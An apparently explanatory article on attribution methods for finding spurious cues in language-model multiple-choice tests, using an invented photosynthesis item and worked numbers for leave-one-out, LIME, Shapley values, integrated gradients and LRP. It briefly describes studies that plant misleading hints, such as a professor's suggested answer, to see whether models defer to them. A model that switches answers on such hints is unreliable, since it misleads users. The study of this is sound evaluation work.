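# Attribution methods for detecting spurious cues in multiple-choice evaluation of language models

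## What is a spurious cue in a multiple-choice test?

Attribution methods are techniques for explaining a machine-learning model's output. For a language model, they split the prompt into small pieces of text and score each piece's influence on the output. Some researchers use them on multiple-choice tests, a standard tool for measuring language models' knowledge. A model can pick the right option because it understood the question or because something else in the prompt, or in its training, led it to that option. The researchers hope the scores will distinguish the two cases.

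### The parts of an item

A test item, in the form in which a model receives it, might look like this:

```
Answer with the letter of the correct option.
Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
A. Oxygen
B. Carbon dioxide
C. Helium
D. Argon
A professor thinks the answer is A.
Answer:
```

The top line is the instruction. The question below it is the *stem*, a term from educational testing. Four *options* follow, one correct and three *distractors*, each with an *option label* such as "A." in front. The model has to continue the text after "Answer:". An experimenter added the line about the professor to the original item, and it points to a wrong option. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, appended almost exactly this sentence to questions from MMLU, a large benchmark of exam-style questions in many subjects. For comparison, they also replaced the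 professor with "my friend" or "my dog".

Before the model processes this text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into *tokens*, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. "Oxygen" may be a single token and "photosynthesis" two or three, depending on the model. Some tokens, called *formatting tokens*, only lay out the prompt. These are the labels, the line breaks, the answer instruction, and the special markers that show a chat model where a user's message begins. They contain no information about botany, but they pass through the same computation as the other tokens. The letter A stands alone three times in the example, as a label, as the professor's choice and as the article in "A professor", and a method that scores single tokens has to distinguish the three.

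### From logits to an answer

At the end of the prompt, the model computes a raw score, the *logit*, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Under letter scoring, the evaluator takes whichever of the four letters has the highest logit after "Answer:" as the model's choice.

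As an invented example, suppose that without the professor's line the logits are 2 for A, 4 for B, and −1 each for C and D. Among the four letters, B then has a probability of 87% and A has 12%. If the line adds 2.5 to A's logit and leaves the others alone, A rises to 62% and B falls to 38%, so the model's choice changes from B to A. Real hints seem to work roughly this way. In three small models, Guo and colleagues found that a hint raised the log-odds of the hinted option (the logarithm of its probability divided by the combined probability of the others) and left the ratios among the other options nearly unchanged. However, they estimated the probabilities by sampling up to 500 reasoned answers per question rather than reading them from the letters' logits.

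The other usual procedure, text scoring, leaves the list of options out of the prompt. The model receives the stem and "Answer:", and the evaluator appends each option in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

ℓ(option) = log P(token 1 | prompt) + log P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

The option with the highest total log-probability, ℓ, counts as the model's answer. Researchers often call this cloze scoring, after the school exercise of filling in a blank. Each additional token adds a negative number to ℓ, so "Carbon dioxide" tends to score lower than "Oxygen" simply because it is longer. Evaluators therefore divide ℓ by the option's length in characters or tokens, or subtract log P(option), the log-probability of the option without the question, so that a phrase does not score higher just for being common. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) gives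 the formulas. These corrections do not always select the same option.

The scoring procedure can change a model's accuracy a great deal. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, compared text scoring with letter answers on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. OpenAI's Codex model scored 43.0% with uncorrected text scoring, 65.6% with the best correction and 83.0% with letters. GPT-3 did better with text, scoring 57.4% with the best text scoring and 41.4% with letters. Robinson et al. attribute the difference to how well a model can match a letter to its option text, which GPT-3 did badly.

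It also matters for cues, because a cue can exist under one procedure and not the other. Under text scoring, the model's input does not include the competing options, so their order cannot affect the result, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out. For the same reason, "the answer is A" would refer to nothing, and the professor would have to name oxygen. An option like "none of the above" makes no sense either, which *OLMES* (2024), a proposed evaluation standard, lists as a limitation of text scoring. Evaluators can use neither procedure when a commercial model's probabilities are not accessible. The common workaround, described in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), is to let the model write an answer and grade the text.

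### Relevant to what?

A *relevant cue* is a part of the prompt that bears on which option is correct, given what the testers want to measure. In the example, the stem and the option texts are relevant. The words "take in" matter as much as "photosynthesis", since oxygen is the gas that plants give off. A *spurious cue* is a part or property of the prompt that affects the model's answer but does not bear on correctness in the way the testers intend. If a model answers B with the same confidence whether or not the professor appears, the line about the professor is not a spurious cue, because it does not affect the answer.

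*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the problem across machine learning, gives a more formal definition. Some features of an input count as relevant to the task. A correlation between any other feature and the right answer is spurious, and a model that relies on such a correlation takes a shortcut. The survey's running example is a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well by using the background. The water is a spurious feature if the aim is to recognise birds by their characteristics, but if the aim is to sort the same photographs by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird is spurious.

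The professor is a harder case, because in ordinary life an expert's opinion is evidence. Guo and colleagues work out how much. Take a source who names the correct option with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, hearing this source name A should raise the log-odds of A by

log(3r / (1 − r)).

At r = 25% (pure guessing), this is zero, and below 25% it is negative. In the invented logits, A trailed B by 2, so a careful reasoner starting from those probabilities should switch to A if the professor is right more than about 71% of the time. Most people would expect a professor to be that accurate on school biology, so a model that switches to A is not obviously irrational. It has still failed the item if the item is meant to test whether the model knows what plants take in. But if the testers wanted to measure how well a model uses advice,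 the line about the professor would be the most relevant part of the prompt.

There is some reason to doubt that models weigh advice in this way. When Guo and colleagues told two models how accurate the source was, both still moved towards the hinted option at a declared accuracy of 25%, and even at 0%. Raising the declared accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89 units of log-odds, but the increase was 1.46 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B. The dog's hint produced an average shift of at least 2 units in both. These are very small models, and larger ones may well weigh advice better, but it is too generous to say that these two used the professor as evidence.

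### Four kinds of spurious cue

Spurious cues fall into four kinds: a phrase in the prompt, a property of the layout, a relation among the options, and prior exposure to the item in training. The kind of cue makes a large difference when trying to highlight the tokens that influenced the model's answer.

A cue that is a phrase, such as the professor's line, is easy to highlight because its tokens are next to each other. Researchers have planted many such phrases. Those in *Lie to Me* (2026) include a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model chose the option in an earlier conversation, and a claim to have broken into the answer key. A *planted cue* like these is useful because the experimenter knows where it is. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, report that their cues made reasoning models (models trained to write out a chain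 of reasoning before answering) switch to the suggested option around 10% to 30% of the time. Chance variation and general sensitivity to wording produced switches in about 1% to 5% of cases.

Layout cues are harder to trace to particular tokens. One of the hints in *Lie to Me* adds no text. It moves a wrong option to position A and keeps the others in order. Some models favour a position or a letter regardless of which option is there. Robinson and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3 chose "A" when that was pizza and again when it was French beans. An option's position has no token of its own, and the nearest thing to highlight is the label "A.". But an unbiased model that answers with letters also needs the labels, so a high score on "A." would be expected from both a biased model and a competent one. Some layout cues do add a token, such as the black square that Chua and Evans put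 next to the correct option in a series of worked examples and then next to a possibly wrong option in the real question. Even then, the square works as a cue only because of the earlier examples.

When the cue is a relation among the options, all the tokens involved are in the text, but no single token is the cue. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit that uses language models to find flaws in test items, discusses a question about what belongs in a recycling bin. The options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. The soda can is correct, but it is also the only drink container, so a guesser who looks for the odd one out gets the point. The photosynthesis item has the same weakness, because carbon dioxide has the longest name and is the only compound, while the other three options are elements. A highlight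 on "Carbon dioxide" would be equally consistent with a model that knows some botany and one that picks whichever option looks different.

A model can sometimes find the right answer from the options alone by working out what the question was. For example, it might infer the missing question from the fact that motor oil, styrofoam and medicine do not go into recycling, and then answer it. Balepur and colleagues regard this as much less of a problem than using a spurious cue, since the model has in effect answered the question as intended. To separate the two cases, they have models answer without seeing the question and then guess what it was. They count an item as having a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question does not match the real one.

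A model may also be influenced by having seen an item in training. This stretches the definition of a cue, because the answer depends on a match between the prompt and something the model has stored, and the prompt is familiar only relative to that model's training data. Balepur and colleagues treat such contamination as a separate flaw from shortcuts. They searched the web for the items of twelve benchmarks and found 47% of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, online. Presence on the web is only a proxy for presence in the training data, which developers do not fully disclose, but models tended to score higher on the items that the search found. Contamination is probably the worst case for a highlight, because any word of the stem can help to call up a memorised answer. High attribution scores on "photosynthesis" and "take in", the words one would hope to see highlighted,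 are therefore compatible with plain recall.

### What accuracy leaves open

A very high test score does not rule out help from spurious cues. On the leaderboard of 19 November 2026 in OpenRouter's *GPQA Diamond*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 96.5% on a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model providers, ran the test itself. Top scores are now so close together that the evaluation firm Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, according to its own *GPQA Diamond* page. Gemini's score means about seven wrong answers, which limits how often a cue can have misled the model into a wrong option but not how often a cue helped it choose the right one. Accuracy counts every match with the answer key equally, whether the model used physics, relied on an odd-one-out pattern or had seen the question before.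 OpenRouter cautions that some of the questions may end up in training data and that scores can depend on how an evaluator handles answer positions.

Attribution methods are meant to show what influenced an individual answer. A method gives each token an *attribution score*, which measures how much the token contributed to a chosen output, such as the logit of the letter B. High scores should fall on the stem and the option texts if the model answered from knowledge, and on the professor's line if it followed the professor. This would be most useful where accuracy can't distinguish the two. If the line had read "A professor thinks the answer is B", a model that knows the botany and a model that defers to professors would both get the item right, and only the scores could show a difference between them.

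## How do attribution methods score the tokens of a prompt?

Attribution methods score tokens in one of two ways. Some change the prompt, run the model again and record how much its output changes. Others leave the prompt as it is and work backwards through the model's internal computation, from the output to the tokens. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang et al., 2023) calls these perturbation-based and gradient-based methods. Perturbation-based methods require only a model that responds to prompts, while gradient-based methods require access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

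A token's contribution is measured against a version of the prompt without that token, so every method has to specify what that version looks like. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many of the disagreements between methods to choices of this kind rather than to errors.

### Eight versions of one prompt

The photosynthesis item has three removable parts: the stem (S), the professor's line (H, for hint) and the answer instruction (L). The four options always stay in place. The output to explain, called the *target*, is the *margin*, A's logit minus B's. It is positive when oxygen (A), the professor's choice, has the higher logit, and negative when carbon dioxide (B), the correct answer, does. The table gives margins for the eight possible versions. These margins are invented and unrelated to the invented logits in the previous section.

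| Parts present besides the options | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| S | −2 |
| H | +1 |
| L | 0 |
| S and H | +1 |
| S and L | −3 |
| H and L | +3 |
| S, H and L | +1 |

The full prompt gives a margin of 1 towards A. Removing the professor changes it to 3 towards B. The instruction has no effect alone, but it adds 2 towards A when only the professor is also present, and 1 towards B when only the stem is. In the formulas below, v(SL) is the margin with the stem and the instruction present, and the other versions are written the same way.

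### Leave-one-out erasure

The simplest score for a part is the change in the target when that part alone goes missing:

score(i) = v(all parts) − v(all parts except i)

The professor's line scores 1 − (−3) = +4, the stem 1 − 3 = −2 and the instruction 1 − 1 = 0. A positive score means that the part pushes the model towards A. This method is also called erasure, occlusion or feature ablation. It requires running the model once for the full prompt and once more for each part.

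These scores add up to 2, but adding all three parts to the bare options moves the margin by only 1, so the scores are not shares of the margin. Each one measures the effect of a separate hypothetical change to the prompt.

Leave-one-out also fails when two parts of the prompt have the same effect. Suppose the prompt contained a second hint, "My friend thinks the answer is A", in addition to the professor's, and the margin rose by 3 whether one or both hints were present. Removing either hint would leave the other in place, so the margin wouldn't change and both hints would score zero.

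### LIME: many random deletions and a linear fit

One remedy is to delete several parts at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method of this kind called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The program draws random sets of words to keep, runs the model on each shortened text, and fits a linear formula to the results:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

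Here z₁ is 1 if word 1 is present and 0 if it is missing, and the coefficient w₁ is that word's score. The fit minimises the squared error

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the model's output on the shortened text. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes texts close to the original count for more. For text, D is the cosine distance from the original, and the user chooses the width σ. To keep the result readable, the program first selects a limited number of words with the lasso, a regression technique that drops weak predictors.

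The photosynthesis example has only eight versions, so LIME can use them all without sampling. If each missing part halves a version's weight, the fit gives coefficients of −1.78 for the stem, +3.22 for the professor and +0.22 for the instruction. If all eight versions count equally, the coefficients are −1.75, +2.75 and +0.25. If the weights drop off very steeply, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores. A LIME score is thus an average effect over a neighbourhood of similar prompts, and the user chooses the neighbourhood's size.

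A linear formula cannot represent parts of a prompt that strengthen or weaken each other's effects. With the halving weights, it predicts a margin of about 2.5 for the prompt that has only the professor's line, but the true margin is 1. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the sampled texts and reporting that fit with the explanation.

In the best-known demonstration of LIME, a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism was 94% accurate on texts held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on spurious cues, words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re" that come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. One would hope to make similar discoveries on a multiple-choice test, but the conditions in this demonstration were close to ideal, because the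 cues were single words and the classifier ignored word order.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in the early 1950s to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players of a cooperative game. For a prompt, the parts are the players and the target, here the margin, is the payoff. The method adds the parts to the prompt one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the margin. A part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders, of which there are six for three parts.

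| Order of arrival | S | H | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, H, L | −2 | +3 | 0 |
| S, L, H | −2 | +4 | −1 |
| H, S, L | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| H, L, S | −2 | +1 | +2 |
| L, S, H | −3 | +4 | 0 |
| L, H, S | −2 | +3 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−1.83** | **+2.67** | **+0.17** |

Each row adds up to 1, the margin of the full prompt minus that of the bare options, so the averages add up to 1 as well. The general formula groups the orders by which parts came earlier:

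φ(i) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of parts that does not include i, |T| is the number of parts in T, and n is the total number of parts. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in T arrive before i. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal scores, a part that never changes the value of a set it joins gets zero, and the scores for a combination of two games are the same combination of the separate scores.

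The professor gets +4 from leave-one-out but +2.67 here because of interactions. An interaction is the effect of a group of parts beyond the effects of its members and the smaller groups within it. The stem alone contributes −2 and the professor alone +1, which add up to −1. The margin with both is +1, so their interaction is +2. The interaction between the stem and the instruction is −1, and between the professor and the instruction it is +2. The three-way interaction is −1.

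Shapley's rule divides each interaction equally among its members, while leave-one-out credits every member with the whole of it:

Shapley value of H = 1 + 2/2 + 2/2 − 1/3 = 2.67

Leave-one-out score of H = 1 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 4

The instruction's leave-one-out score of zero is the sum of three interactions (−1, +2 and −1), and its Shapley value of 0.17 is its share of the same three. A reader could not tell from either score that the instruction triples the professor's effect, from +1 to +3, when the stem is missing. Sarpong and Commey describe extensions that score pairs of parts directly. These would suit a cue that exists only as a relation between options, such as the lone drink container among the recycling options.

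An exact calculation needs the target for all 2ⁿ subsets, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 parts. A prompt of 60 tokens has more than 10¹⁸ subsets. In practice, researchers average over a random sample of orders, each of which takes about n runs. The estimate is right on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled.

Kernel SHAP gets to the same values through a regression like LIME's. It gives a version with k of the n parts present the weight

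(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts out of n. The fit must also match the target exactly for the empty and the full prompt. With three parts, the six versions in between all get the same weight, and the fit returns −1.83, +2.67 and +0.17. On longer prompts Kernel SHAP works from a sample of the versions and is only approximate.

The Banzhaf value, an alternative from the same branch of game theory, averages a part's contributions over all subsets of the other parts, weighting each subset equally. In the example it gives −1.75, +2.75 and +0.25, the same as LIME with equal weights. These add up to 1.25, which does not match the margin. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) computes exact Banzhaf values for prompts with four fields, using the log-probability of each candidate number as the payoff. Dividing the prompt this coarsely leaves only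 16 combinations, so sampling is unnecessary.

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) adapts the game to models that return only text. The payoff for a shortened prompt is the similarity between the model's responses to the shortened and full prompts, measured by word overlap, with distinctive words counting for more. The method runs every prompt that lacks exactly one token, plus a random sample of other combinations. A token's score is the average similarity when the prompt includes it minus the average when the prompt doesn't. Computed over all subsets, this difference is the Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value that the method is named after.

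For multiple-choice items, the payoff is also crude. If the model responds with a single letter, the response either matches or does not, so a cue that cuts the margin from 4 to 0.5 does not change the payoff. Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the method by inserting random words into prompts. The original words scored higher than the inserted ones by 0.033 on average, compared with 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should show no gap, so part of the 0.033 may well be noise. Sampling became more accurate once it covered at least 40% of all combinations, which would mean about 420,000 responses for a 20-token prompt.

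### What to remove, and what to put in its place

So far, the parts have been three blocks of text, each present or missing. With Captum, Meta's open-source library for PyTorch models, the user must choose what counts as a part and what replaces it. Captum offers leave-one-out, LIME, Kernel SHAP, sampled Shapley values and integrated gradients. Version 0.7 adapted these methods to language models.

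One demonstration by Miglani and colleagues uses the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The method replaces the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun with alternatives, such as Sarah for Dave and Seattle for Palm Coast, and scores each part by its effect on the log-probability of a continuation about golfing, hiking and cooking. "Palm Coast" scored +1.08 for golfing and "lawyer" +0.76, while "Dave" scored +0.47 for golfing and −0.45 for cooking. These scores are relative to the replacements, so different substitute cities could change the score for "Palm Coast".

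Random deletions produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, which is why it helps to replace whole phrases with plausible substitutes. Replacing only "Palm" would create a city that does not exist, and the model's output might then change more because of the strange wording than because of the missing information. Deleting the professor's line measures the line's whole effect, including the effect of mentioning a professor. Changing its letter from A to C keeps the professor and isolates the effect of naming A rather than C. Both comparisons are sensible, but they can give different scores.

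Attribution methods can also average over many replacements. The stem could be replaced with random questions from the rest of the benchmark, or only with questions that fit the four gases. Sarpong and Commey explain that these two averages agree in general only if the parts are statistically independent, which a stem and its options are not.

Shapley scores also depend on how the prompt is divided into parts, even when the model and the prompt stay the same. When the stem and the instruction were separate parts, their scores added up to −1.67 and the professor's was +2.67. If they are combined into one part, the calculation has two players, and the combined part scores −1.5 while the professor's score drops to +2.5.

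### Gradients

Gradient methods avoid rerunning the model on shortened prompts. A language model first turns each token into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Unlike the token itself, these numbers can be changed slightly, and the gradient lists how fast the target would change with each one. One run forwards and one backwards through the model give the gradients for all tokens.

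To get one score per token, one has to combine the gradients g₁, g₂, … of its embedding numbers x₁, x₂, …. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, use both of the common formulas:

gradient score = |g₁| + |g₂| + …

gradient × input = g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + …

They also try squares instead of absolute values in the upper formula. Both versions measure sensitivity without direction, so a high score on the professor's line would not show whether the line favours A or B. Gradient × input gives a signed score, which estimates how much the target would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the target changes linearly.

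That assumption is exact only for linear models. For example, the function f = x₁ × x₂ has a gradient of 1 with respect to each variable at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so gradient × input gives each variable a score of 1. The scores total 2, twice the value of the function. Gradient × input counts the interaction twice, as leave-one-out does.

A more serious failure is *saturation*. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function

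f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. As x grows from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero. A gradient method therefore gives x no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

The professor's line could behave the same way. Suppose we fade in its embeddings gradually, with the stem and the instruction already in place. If the margin climbs from −3 to +1 by the halfway point and then stays there, the gradient at the full prompt is zero, while the leave-one-out score is still +4. Saturation is more likely when the gradient is taken of a probability instead of the margin. Between two options, a margin of 7 gives A a probability of 99.9%, and another unit of margin adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. When a model gives its answer a probability near 100%, the gradients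 of that probability can be tiny for every token in the prompt.

### Integrated gradients and the reference input

Integrated gradients, the solution that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients along the whole way from an "empty" *reference input* r to the actual input x:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ at the point r + α(x − r) dα

F is the target, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input. In the saturation example with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. For the professor's line in the fading example, the score is the full +4. A token's score is the sum of the scores of its embedding numbers.

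Under mild conditions on F, the scores add up to F(x) − F(r), a property called *completeness*. In practice, a sum over small steps approximates the integral, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of F(x) − F(r), though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend comparing the total with F(x) − F(r) and adding steps if the two do not match. This check detects numerical errors but not a badly chosen reference.

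For images, the usual reference is a black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings, which correspond to no actual text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding is the limiting case of an unimportant word. Arras and colleagues have reservations because zero may be a poor reference, and an analyst who does not know the right attribution has no way to tune it.

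Sarpong and Commey use the product x₁ × x₂, again at x₁ = x₂ = 1, to show how much the scores depend on the reference. If both variables are 0 in the reference, each gets a score of ½. If x₁ is 1 in the reference and x₂ is 0, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. As an analogy, x₁ could be the instruction and x₂ the professor's line, with an effect only when both are present. They split the credit if the reference contains neither, but the professor's line gets all of it if the reference keeps the instruction.

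The choice of reference matters for formatting tokens. For their translation model, Sundararajan and colleagues used a reference that zeroed every embedding except those of the start and end markers. An analyst could likewise leave the option labels and chat markers of a test item unchanged in the reference. Those tokens would then score exactly zero because they do not differ from the reference. That zero would result from the analyst's decision and would not be evidence that the model ignores labels. Similarly, the options in the eight-version example have no score only because they are never removed.

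The straight path is also a choice, since other paths between the same two endpoints give the same total but can divide it differently among the tokens. The point halfway between a zero vector and the embedding of "professor" usually doesn't correspond to any word, and Sarpong and Commey point out that training does not constrain the model's gradients in such regions.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients with axioms because they could find no experiment that separated a faulty attribution from a faulty model. One axiom, *sensitivity*, requires a nonzero score for a feature when the input differs from the reference only in that feature and the output differs too. Plain gradients violate this, as the saturation example shows. Another, *implementation invariance*, requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function. They argue that integrated gradients is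 the only method of its class that also treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They offer four other sets of axioms that single the method out within a class of methods. An analyst who accepts one of these sets has a reason to prefer integrated gradients, but the axioms do not specify which reference to use.

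### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the target's value at the output and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the tokens. A network consists of many small units, called neurons, that add up weighted inputs. LRP divides the amount assigned to a neuron, its *relevance*, among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the sum:

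Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) ] × Rⱼ

Here zᵢ is the value of input i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j, zⱼ is the neuron's sum, and Rⱼ is the relevance that neuron j has received. The small number ε prevents division by zero.

For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. If they contribute 3 and −2, they receive 6 and −4, because the contributions sum to only 1. Contributions that nearly cancel can therefore produce very large scores of opposite sign.

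Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need extra rules because of *attention*. At each position in the text, the model computes weights for the available positions and uses them to combine information from those positions. An early version of LRP for transformers treats these weights as constants, so relevance flows only to the information being combined and not to whatever determined the weights. Suppose the word "professor" only directs the model's attention to the letter A after it. With constant weights, "A" receives the relevance for that step and "professor" receives none.

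AttnLRP, a variant from 2024, sends relevance through both routes. Where the model multiplies an attention weight by a piece of information, each factor receives half of the relevance. The half that goes to the attention weight then has to pass back through the softmax that produced it. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, describe the rule for this step, which in simplified notation is

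Rᵢ(before) = xᵢ × (Rᵢ(after) − sᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ(after))

where xᵢ is an input to the softmax and sᵢ is the corresponding output. It is the same as applying gradient × input to the softmax alone.

LRP and AttnLRP need one forward and one backward pass, as plain gradients do. Arras and colleagues show that gradient × input returns LRP or AttnLRP scores after a few changes to the model's code that leave its outputs unchanged. They apply LRP to the difference between two logits, so the method can also explain the margin of answer A over answer B.

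In principle, the token scores add up to the target, but constants inside the network, called biases, absorb part of the relevance, and AttnLRP's softmax rule does not preserve the total either. Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP can also violate implementation invariance by constructing two small networks that give identical outputs for every input but receive different LRP scores. An LRP score is therefore a share of the target under a particular set of rules for a particular network. LRP does not require a separate reference input, but the choice of rules affects the scores in a similar way.

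Because the rules depend on the architecture, the software must be updated for new models. According to Lee and Millan Arias, the original AttnLRP toolbox supports Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers, using a separate modified copy of the model for each family. Their alternative defines rules for 47 basic mathematical operations, and it handled 99.92% of the operations in 15 architectures without model-specific code. That figure measures compatibility, not whether the scores are correct. They describe the method as practical for models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

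### Why not read the attention weights directly?

Attention weights cover only part of the route from token to answer, although the model already computes them and they seem to show which tokens it used. Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection in 2017 about an older type of network, in which information could also travel through memory cells. In a transformer, the attention weights leave out what information the model takes from each position and how later layers process it.

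Attention weights are also the same whether one wants to explain the logit of A or the logit of B, and because they are never negative, they cannot show that a token lowered an option's logit. Sarpong and Commey cite studies in which very different attention patterns led to nearly identical predictions. Some researchers still defend attention as one plausible explanation among several. *Attention rollout* multiplies the weights of successive layers to follow information through the whole network, but it still gives the same scores for A and B.

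### What the scores mean, and who can compute them

For a prompt with n parts, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | What a part's score measures | Cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Change in the target when only this part is missing | n + 1 runs | Outputs |
| LIME | Coefficient in a linear fit to similar prompts | As many runs as the user samples, often thousands | Outputs |
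| Shapley values | Average contribution over all orders of arrival | 2ⁿ runs, or about n per sampled order | Outputs |
| Gradient | Sensitivity to a tiny change in the embedding | 1 forward and 1 backward run | Weights |
| Gradient × input | Linear estimate of the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero | 1 forward and 1 backward run | Weights |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the difference from the reference, along a straight path | Typically 20 to 300 forward and backward runs | Weights |
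| LRP and AttnLRP | Share of the target under the propagation rules | 1 forward and 1 backward run | Weights |

Since these are different quantities, two correct calculations can rank the same tokens differently. Suppose the prompt with two redundant hints, where either the professor or the friend adds 3 to the margin, also contains a phrase that independently adds 1. Leave-one-out gives each hint 0, because removing only one changes nothing, and gives the phrase 1, so the phrase ranks first. Shapley values split the hints' joint contribution of 3 equally, giving each hint 1.5 and the phrase 1, so the phrase ranks last.

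Shapley values and integrated gradients can also disagree, even with the same reference. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with zeros as the reference, integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the path. Shapley values give each variable ½, because the function stays at 0 until both variables are raised. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, acknowledge that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

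Such disagreement is common in practice. For a comparison of six methods on four tasks, Sarpong and Commey report a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods use the same reference, notion of absence and way of perturbing the input. A researcher who finds the professor's line at the top of one ranking and in the middle of another should therefore compare the methods' settings before drawing conclusions about the model.

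Researchers can reach a closed model only through an API, an online interface that lets programs send it prompts. They therefore can't use gradients, integrated gradients, LRP or attention weights. They can still use leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values, but how well these work depends on what the API returns. If it returns log-probabilities for the letters, the difference between two of them equals the margin, and the eight versions of the photosynthesis prompt take eight calls. If it returns only text, researchers can use TokenSHAP's similarity measure, or ask repeatedly and count the answers, as Guo and colleagues did with up to 500 samples per question. With 500 samples each, the eight versions would take 4,000 calls for a single test item, and if B never appeared among the 500 answers to one version, that version's margin would have no finite estimate.

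## Which output should be explained: the letter, the option text or the gap between two options?

An attribution score explains one number, called the target. For a multiple-choice item, the target can be the logit or probability of the chosen letter, the log-probability of an option's text, or the margin between two options. If the model returns only text, the target can be the distance between its responses to the full and shortened prompts, as in TokenSHAP and the similar method gSMILE. *DeltaTrace* (2026) explains the score of any chosen part of a response, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer.

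The choice matters because a model that answers "A" to the photosynthesis question has both answered with a letter, rather than a word or a sentence, and picked that letter over the other three. The invented logits below separate these two behaviours and give the same margins as the eight-version table.

| Prompt | Logit of A | Logit of B | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6 | 5 | 1 |
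| Without the answer instruction | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Without the professor's line | 3 | 6 | −3 |

If the analyst uses leave-one-out to explain the logit of A, the instruction and the professor's line each score 6 − 3 = 3. If the target is the margin, the instruction scores 0 and the professor's line scores 4, as before.

The instruction raises both letters by 3 because it makes the model more likely to answer with a letter. If the target is a single letter, the instruction's score includes this increase, and a reader could easily conclude that the professor mattered no more than the request for a letter. The scores correctly explain why the model wrote "A" rather than, say, "Oxygen", but to find a spurious cue, we need to know why it wrote "A" rather than "B".

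The margin cancels only the effects that are equal on both letters' logits. If the label "A." raises A's logit more than B's, the label's score is the difference between the two increases. The margin also doesn't show which logit changed. The professor's line scores −1 when the logit of B is explained, so its margin score of 4 combines a rise of 3 for A and a fall of 1 for B. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to a related technique, warns that a change in a logit difference can come from either side. The two separate scores are therefore worth reporting along with the margin's.

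### Contrastive explanation

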